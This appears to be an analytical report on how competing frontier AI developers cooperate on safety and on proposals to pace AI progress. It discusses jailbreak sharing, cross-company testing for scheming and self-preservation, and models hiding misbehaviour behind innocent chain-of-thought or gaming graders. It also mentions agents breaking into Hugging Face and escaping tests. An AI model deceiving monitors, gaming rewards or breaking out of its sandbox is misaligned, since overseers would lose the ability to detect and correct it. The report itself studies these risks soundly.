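The frontier developers have kept a few channels open for direct technical cooperation, even while they hire away one another's staff and mock one another in advertisements. They use these channels to warn one another about attackers and to test each other's models with some safeguards switched off. Such work requires direct contact, while a developer can copy a competitor's published safety policy without speaking to the competitor.

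### The Frontier Model Forum

Competing frontier developers cooperate on technical work mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. At its launch, the Forum invited other frontier developers willing to collaborate on safety to take part (Frontier Model Forum, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

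The Frontier Model Forum had published 18 short briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to its *Publications*. Most deal with testing models for dangerous biological or hacking abilities, or with what a safety framework should contain. One from 2024 is about measuring training compute, which the Forum's member companies seldom disclose.

The Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that it had also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Anthropic now spends about that much on compute every two and a quarter hours. The Forum's policy against lobbying probably helps to hold it together, since Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing sides in the midterms.

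### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks to national security and public safety. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year settling what it would cover and what legal protection they needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards)
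- threats, meaning people who try to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and the methods they use
- "capabilities of concern," such as an ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Sharing is voluntary. Around the time of the agreement, the Forum also arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and misuse that OpenAI had found.

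Pooling this kind of information can help a lot, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Suppose each of the six members independently finds 30 percent of the jailbreaks that threaten them all. If they share everything, each will know about 88 percent of them (1 − 0.7^6). The real gain is smaller, because companies tend to find the same easy jailbreaks.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" questions about biology and hacking, which either a student or a criminal might ask. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. That would close a gap, since an attacker who fails with Claude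 or ChatGPT can turn to a model from outside the Forum, such as Grok.

### Work against distillation and jailbreaks

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect unauthorized distillation. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed this and that Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

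Competing developers have good reason to share information about distillers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that ordinary users can make the same requests as distillers. Someone who asks a model to correct a draft of some reasoning may simply want it corrected, so no single request proves much. A reseller caught by one company may also have thousands of accounts with the others, and they can find those accounts sooner if they know what to look for.

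The Forum presents distillation as a safety problem because the copy can acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. That danger is real, but the companies also have a commercial motive to prevent distillation. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that US officials estimate it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies' cooperation against distillation is therefore weak evidence that they would work together on safety where it cost them money.

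Companies may also be unsure what they can legally share. In June Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

The Frontier Model Forum's newest project is a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, November 10). According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the scale combines four scores: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is for others to discover. Without a common scale, two companies might rate the same jailbreak differently and fix minor problems before serious ones. The Forum is still checking whether different assessors reach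 similar ratings, and is taking public comments until December 21.

Anthropic had earlier proposed a very similar scale, with five levels from 0 to 4. Its draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The rating therefore depends partly on what other companies release. If a competitor offered the same hacking ability without safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocked it in Claude would get a lower rating.

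### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

Neither company had to reveal much. All the models were already public, and OpenAI (2025) ran its tests through the same interface that Anthropic's customers use. As their main concession, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, such as filters that would have blocked the test questions.

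Here is what OpenAI found:

| Behavior tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions; o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning switched on and o4-mini did worse |

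OpenAI warned against reading the results as a ranking. It had developed the conversations for the first test by attacking its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, sabotage, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It found none of them seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

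Some of Anthropic's scenarios were new to OpenAI, such as tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing by the people it worked for. This is probably the best argument for such exchanges, since a company can easily miss the same problem in testing that it missed in training. But the exercise came too late to affect any release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results appeared.

The two companies don't appear to have published a second exchange. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot alongside its own (Anthropic, 2026), but there is no sign that the other developers took part. A company can do that kind of testing with an ordinary account, as long as the competitor doesn't close it, but it needs the competitor's help to test a model before release or without its outer safeguards.

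### Papers with authors from several companies

Researchers at competing companies still write papers together. In July 2025, more than 40 of them, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, universities and safety organizations, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that the text a reasoning model writes before answering gives developers a rare chance to catch bad behavior early. On hard problems, the model has to use this text as working memory, so a person or another model can read it for signs of a plan to cheat or cause harm.

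The paper also warned that developers could easily lose the chance to monitor models by reading their reasoning. If a developer penalizes a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. Further training may turn the written reasoning into shorthand that nobody can follow, and new designs might let models reason without writing anything down. The paper recommended that developers measure how well they can monitor each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train the next one.

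This advice is easy to follow as long as the most capable models reason in readable text. If a design with hidden reasoning turned out to be much cheaper, a company that refused to use it could fall behind, and a joint paper would not stop its competitors from adopting the design. Developers also now hide most raw reasoning from customers to prevent distillation, so outsiders can't easily check whether it is still readable.

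On December 3, 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and two safety non-profits, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The paper gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for the same total compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks.

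As a simplified example, suppose a model makes a million attempts, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in at most 100,000 attempts. With a thousand kinds of task, that falls to 1,000. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards and providing it, could earn a reward in all million attempts in both cases. That would be a problem for safety, because developers usually add variety to the tasks to make their models more useful.

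Every frontier developer uses reinforcement learning, so they would all benefit from knowing this. Publishing a general theory also reveals much less than publishing a list of the tasks a company trains on. But a paper with authors from several companies doesn't show that the companies shared their training records with each other.

### Common technical standards

The most widely used product of cooperation between competitors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free standard for connecting AI models to other software. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it has little to do with safety. A company that runs a calendar service, for example, sets up a small program called a server. When an AI application connects, the server sends it a list of available actions, such as finding a free hour or adding a meeting, and what information each requires. If the model requests an action, the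 application passes the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

Connecting ten AI applications to 100 services could take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 110 implementations with one, because each application and service needs to support it only once. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation.

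A common standard also makes it easier for customers to switch between models. That probably suited Anthropic in 2024, when OpenAI had far more customers to lose. OpenAI adopted the standard anyway, presumably because its customers wanted the connections others had already built.

Safety standards are developing more slowly. Meserole's testimony cites a May 2026 draft of an American standard for managing frontier AI risks. Companies have less reason to adopt safety standards on their own, since these may require work that customers never notice.

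### What competitors share and what they withhold

Developers share information about attackers' methods, ways of testing models, general safety research and standards for connecting software. They mostly keep private their training data and methods, the details of unreleased models, and their plans for training and release.

Whether competitors share information depends largely on what they would lose by doing so. OpenAI loses almost nothing if Google also blocks a fraudulent reseller or fixes a jailbreak. It may even gain, because a disaster involving any company's model could bring stricter rules for everyone. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter calling for action against AI cyberattacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). But a release date is valuable to a competitor.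 OpenAI seems to have rushed ChatGPT's release because of a rumor about Anthropic's chatbot.

It also matters whether a company gains by breaking the arrangement. A developer that abandoned MCP would mostly hurt itself, because its models would no longer connect to other people's software. A developer that broke an agreement to delay a release could take customers from everyone who kept it. Competitors would also struggle to check whether a developer was complying. A company that receives a jailbreak from a competitor can test it within minutes, but it can't easily tell whether that competitor has described its next training run honestly.

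The law pushes in the same direction. Lawfare notes that collaboration involving unreleased models and proprietary safety research may face greater antitrust uncertainty.

"Capabilities of concern" are the hardest part of the Forum's agreement because a company that warns five competitors about what its unreleased model can do also tells them how far ahead it is. The Forum says its members have shared such information, but its examples are all of vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and safety protocols.

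The Forum doesn't publish how many warnings its members exchange, how quickly they send them or which members contribute, so outsiders can't tell how much information passes through it. The jailbreaks themselves should be kept secret for good reasons, but publishing a yearly count would help an attacker very little. Because sharing is voluntary, a member could read everyone else's warnings and offer few of its own. There could also be more cooperation than is visible, since researchers at different companies talk privately and leave no public record.

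Governments seem to have learned less about AI risks than they needed to. The Forum's founders asked it to share information about risks with governments as well as among companies. But nearly three years later, Meserole told Congress that the newest models' hacking abilities had followed a visible trend, and that policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low."

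## Attempts to slow down together

Developers that warn one another about jailbreaks still build their next models as fast as they can. In 2026 people at several of the companies began asking for a way to slow down together. They call this pacing, deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. By early December six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House and Anthropic had begun letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but the companies had no agreement that limited how fast they advanced capabilities.

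### The employees' request

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers coordinate a pause. Amodei separately argued that government should have the power to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such a power might stop a particular release, but developers could still race until a regulator stepped in.

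In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In their view, every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the tools to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

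The employees' request was modest, which probably made it easier to sign. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they proposed no limit or date. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. People with that much authority could slow their own companies somewhat without any new tools, so presumably they think slowing down alone would do little good. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

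### Amodei's three steps

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave supporters of pacing a concrete example. Pachocki, who had signed the statement, published an essay in September, and Amodei followed with a plan on September 12.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is that Amodei thinks a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause as much as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

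He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress," with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

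Amodei had not supported earlier calls to slow down, such as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. He thinks that pause made little sense because researchers couldn't have used the time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act on their own in any serious way, and he compares studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes that if slowing down gained even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, safety researchers could greatly reduce the risk.

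He is probably right about the research, but governments and companies also need time to set up audits, pass laws and work out how to check on one another. They could have done much of that with the models of 2023. If they had started then, some of the tools the employees asked for in July 2026 might already exist.

OpenAI responded on September 21 by calling for international technical standards led by the United States, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). That overlaps with Amodei's second step but leaves out the harder half, which is limiting the pace of development. A developer that meets a testing standard can still go as fast as it likes. Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards again on November 30. In September, Musk signed the White House accord, which commits xAI to audits but not to any particular pace.

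### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators usually test a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks before its release. An embedded evaluator would stay at the company, much like an employee. Amodei wants such evaluators to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator who sees internal models could also let competitors learn sooner that a developer had broken a pacing agreement.

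Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work. It is the only one of his three steps that any company is known to have started.

He compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place in large banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers to demand records and order changes, while an evaluator such as METR is at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason not to offend it. Even supervisors with legal powers don't always act in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

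Secrecy is another difficulty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its October assessment of the company, and an embedded evaluator will see even more information that competitors want. But a pacing agreement might not require the evaluator to publish much. It could tell the other companies whether Anthropic was within an agreed limit without revealing how the newest model works. Competitors would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so it would help if the same organization, or several that use the same methods, worked at every company.

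### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers AI in general. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

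The table summarizes the wording in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), along with the questions it leaves open.

| Subject | What the companies promised | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | How much danger is too much, and what happens then |
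| Internal audit | To have a team check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Whether the team can overrule executives |
| External audit | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, what it sees and whether it publishes |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Whether the committee can stop a training run |
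| Cooperation | To meet regularly and update safety standards | How the companies decide, and what happens if they disagree |
| Enforcement | Nothing, though laws may make sense "over time" | Everything |
| Speed | Nothing | Everything |

The promise about internal controls is better because it covers training as well as release. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before any customer could have used them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording about hacking to incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

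An internal audit team helps only if executives listen to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI employees had warned the company's leaders about safety months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers, and were dismissed. If the report is right, OpenAI had people who saw the problem but needed someone who could make the company act.

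The external auditor only has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended," in the wording that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. If a company designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to break out of a test, and the monitor catches half, the auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. The companies didn't promise to let an auditor judge whether half is enough. Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but this overstates the similarity, since a company could meet this promise with one short audit a year.

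The board committees will probably differ a lot in strength. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors, and Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. Directors on a safety committee at either company would owe their seats to the person they might have to overrule. OpenAI's committee has more formal power, because the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general lets it halt a release.

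Nobody can enforce the accord directly. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. He also reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that signed and then skipped the audits might be sued for misleading customers or investors, but the promises are vague enough that the case would be hard to win. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start." Trump's adviser David Sacks sounded more satisfied, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

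The accord could slow developers a little anyway, because controls take time and computing power. But Gan, in the paper on prizes and shared hazard, expects developers to race faster in response, losing some of the safety gained. The accord sets no minimum for safety work, so by Gan's reasoning the companies could keep every promise in it and still race about as fast as before.

### Five principles for a law

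Amodei returned to the subject in November and proposed American legislation that would include risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development.

The first three would mostly make existing voluntary practices mandatory for every frontier developer, as California's SB 53 has already done with safety frameworks. A legal duty to admit evaluators would be new.

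A speed limit would be much harder to write because it needs a measure of speed that companies can't easily dispute, and there isn't a good one yet. METR's October estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. If the law had limited developers to twice their earlier pace, Anthropic would have been well within the limit by one analysis and far over it by another.

Lawmakers could limit something easier to count, such as the compute a developer uses for research or the share of research that AI does by itself. Both limits have obvious loopholes. A company with a compute limit can look for more efficient methods, and one with a limit on AI-led research can have a person formally approve each of the AI's decisions. The pretraining records that Pachocki and Kaplan published in November and December are an early but incomplete attempt at something better.

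The proposal is still weaker than a pause. Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also says the company has taken voluntary first steps toward all five principles and hopes to formalize them. Until it does, Anthropic can drop them, as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

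By early December 2026 the main measures had reached very different stages:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Tools for pacing the whole frontier | Employees requested them in July |
| OpenAI's two-week partial pause | Carried out in the summer by OpenAI alone |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Promised in September; work had begun by November |
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer | Proposed |
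| Controls, audits and board oversight at six companies | Promised in September; not legally binding |
| Common limits on speed in democratic countries | Proposed |
| A law based on Amodei's five principles | Proposed |
| Coordination with China on pacing | Proposed; the White House has taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents |

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The developers can't simply sign a contract to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the worst kinds, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering their benefits. An agreement not to sell a better model before a certain date looks a lot like a limit on output. A court might instead weigh its benefits against its harm to competition, but the companies couldn't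 count on that.

Developers also couldn't count on safety as an antitrust defense. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that companies can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The developers' argument for pacing relies largely on such a claim, that competition makes them careless.

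Governments have also taken legal action against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the large American carmakers settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. European law forbids agreements that limit "technical development," and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the rules required. In both cases the companies allegedly held back something that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back something they consider dangerous. That difference is important, but it would help the developers in court only if judges accepted their account of the danger.

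The penalties are serious even for companies this rich. An executive can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who can prove they lost money can sue for three times what they lost.

A company that slows down on its own takes no antitrust risk. OpenAI could hold back its largest training run in the summer, and Anthropic could invite evaluators in, because neither needed a competitor's agreement. The legal risk of publicly offering to slow down if others do is less clear. The Federal Trade Commission has accused companies of inviting competitors to collude, in one case over executives' comments about prices on a call with investors. Hassabis and Amodei's comments in January about slowing down were much vaguer, and there is no sign that anyone has objected.

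Competitors can exchange some kinds of safety information with little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. Warnings about jailbreaks and stolen accounts are similar, since they reveal little about prices or plans. Open standards and published test methods are usually safe too, as long as companies don't use them to shut others out. The riskiest exchanges are about release dates, the size of the next training run or chip orders, the kind of information a pacing agreement would depend on.

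An independent body could collect the information from each company and tell the others only whether everyone was keeping to the limit. This would reduce the risk from sharing information, but the limit would still be an agreement between competitors. The president's presence at a signing wouldn't protect the companies either, because the Supreme Court decided in 1940 that informal approval from officials doesn't make a cartel legal. At the regular meetings they promised in the accord, the six companies can therefore talk much more freely about how to audit a model than about when to release one.

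Companies can legally lobby together for a law, and obeying it isn't conspiracy. That is a good reason for Amodei's shift from coordination in September to legislation in November. The Defense Production Act might offer a quicker route. It gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Using it to slow an industry down would be new and would require a willing administration.

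### The dispute over an exemption

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill with an exemption that would let AI companies share information about threats, Mills reports. Senators also tried that year to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning that the leading companies are protecting their position against challengers. Some critics on the left agree. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse," though they accept that the companies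 should hold safety talks and propose a way to structure them. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports a related worry that the safety campaign would push aside American companies that prefer open models.

The critics have a strong case, because a joint slowdown would be worth a lot of money to the leading developers. Each has to keep buying more computing power and releasing better models, mainly to stop customers from leaving. If they all slowed down at once, none would lose customers to the others. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of $39.5 billion a year. A slowdown that eventually cut that bill by a tenth would save it about $4 billion a year, roughly three times its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026. Much of the saving would come later, since Anthropic has already signed contracts for years of computing.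 But any executive would find such an agreement attractive, whether or not AI was dangerous.

A slowdown by the leaders alone, however, would do little to protect their lead. The developers behind them could keep going, and with the best open-weight models only about three months behind, they would soon catch up. The leaders would profit safely only if the limits also held back those followers. A limit that applies only to models more capable than any yet released would mostly restrain the companies asking for it. A rule that made every developer pay for audits and evaluators could instead burden smaller developers most. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could pay for it with less than a day's revenue, while MiniMax would have had to spend about an eighth of its 2025 budget.

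Outsiders also have trouble telling the motives apart, because a company that feared a catastrophe and one that wanted an easier market would both ask for permission to slow down. A narrow exemption would help distinguish them. If it covered only limits that a government agency had approved, ended after a few years and excluded any discussion of prices or customers, a company that really wanted to slow down for safety would lose little by accepting it.

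### The China objection

The Trump administration also objects that China would not pause, so American developers would only give up their lead. Amodei shares much of this concern. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," and wants to keep American limits on chip exports to China. But he replies that pacing isn't a pause, that developers could use their existing lead to be more careful, and that the United States should seek an agreement with China at the same time.

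Epoch AI found that American developers have led Chinese developers by an average of seven months since 2023. If the Americans had that lead and halved their speed while the Chinese continued at full speed, they would lose half a month of it every month, and China would draw level after 14 months. The most advanced AI anywhere would then be seven months behind where it would have been without the slowdown. A stronger or weaker slowdown would change how soon China caught up, but not the length of the delay, which depends only on the lead. With a three-month lead, the delay would be three months.

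That is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. To get the rest, the United States would need a longer lead or some restraint from China.

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American models, through published methods and allegedly through large-scale distillation, and would have less to copy. Limits on chip exports could also lengthen the American lead, leaving more room for a slowdown. Neither effect is easy to measure.

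Partial coordination might still reduce the danger. In Gan's model, a month of delay has to clear a hurdle of 8.25 percentage points when three equal developers race. If all the American developers acted as one and a single, equally strong Chinese competitor stayed outside the agreement, Gan's formula for two developers would put the hurdle at 4.25 points. Both would be more willing to wait than in a race of three, but far less willing than under a rule that covered everyone, where the hurdle is 0.25 points.

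Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep it from getting the best chips, and he doesn't resolve the tension between these aims. China could reasonably suspect that a speed limit would preserve the American lead, and its Commerce Ministry has already threatened countermeasures over the distillation accusations. But rivals have made agreements while competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their nuclear missiles even as each kept developing better ones.

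Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. The hotline would not commit either country to slow down, but it could help them respond to an accident together. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Team Human, a campaign from outside the industry, demands an international agreement to slow AI.

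### What verification would require

Companies or countries that agreed to slow down would want proof that the others were slowing down too. They would need to know where large collections of chips are, what they are used for, and how capable unreleased models are.

The chips are the easiest part to monitor. The hypothetical training run of 5×10^26 operations described earlier would occupy 100,000 H100 chips for almost five months. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. A government would struggle to hide that from satellites or anyone monitoring the electricity grid. A secret site with 10,000 chips would be easier to hide, but the same run would take about four years there.

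But a developer may not need a run of that size. Under the same assumptions about chips, the secret site could train DeepSeek-V3.2, a model about as capable as Grok 4, in about 12 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power its training required. Inspectors who counted only large training runs could therefore miss an important model, and they would miss more as training methods improved.

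It is also difficult to tell from outside what a data center is doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers, so an inspector who measured electricity use might not be able to tell the two apart. Someone would have to see the software or the records of what ran on the chips. Embedded evaluators could do this at a company that cooperates. It would be much harder between rival governments, because an inspector with that access could also steal valuable secrets.

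Better hardware might eventually help inspectors. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, which inspectors could compare with what the developer had declared, without reading the model itself. They would still have to account for chips without this feature, including the millions already in use, and be sure that nobody had bypassed the record-keeping.

The parties would also have to detect cheating quickly enough that it wouldn't be worthwhile. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, so annual inspections would be far too slow. METR needed 11 weeks to examine Anthropic, which had invited the examination. A permanent on-site evaluator could notice a change within days, but only at companies that have one, and somebody would still have to decide how to respond. If the only response to cheating is for everyone else to speed up again, the agreement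 could collapse after a single false alarm.
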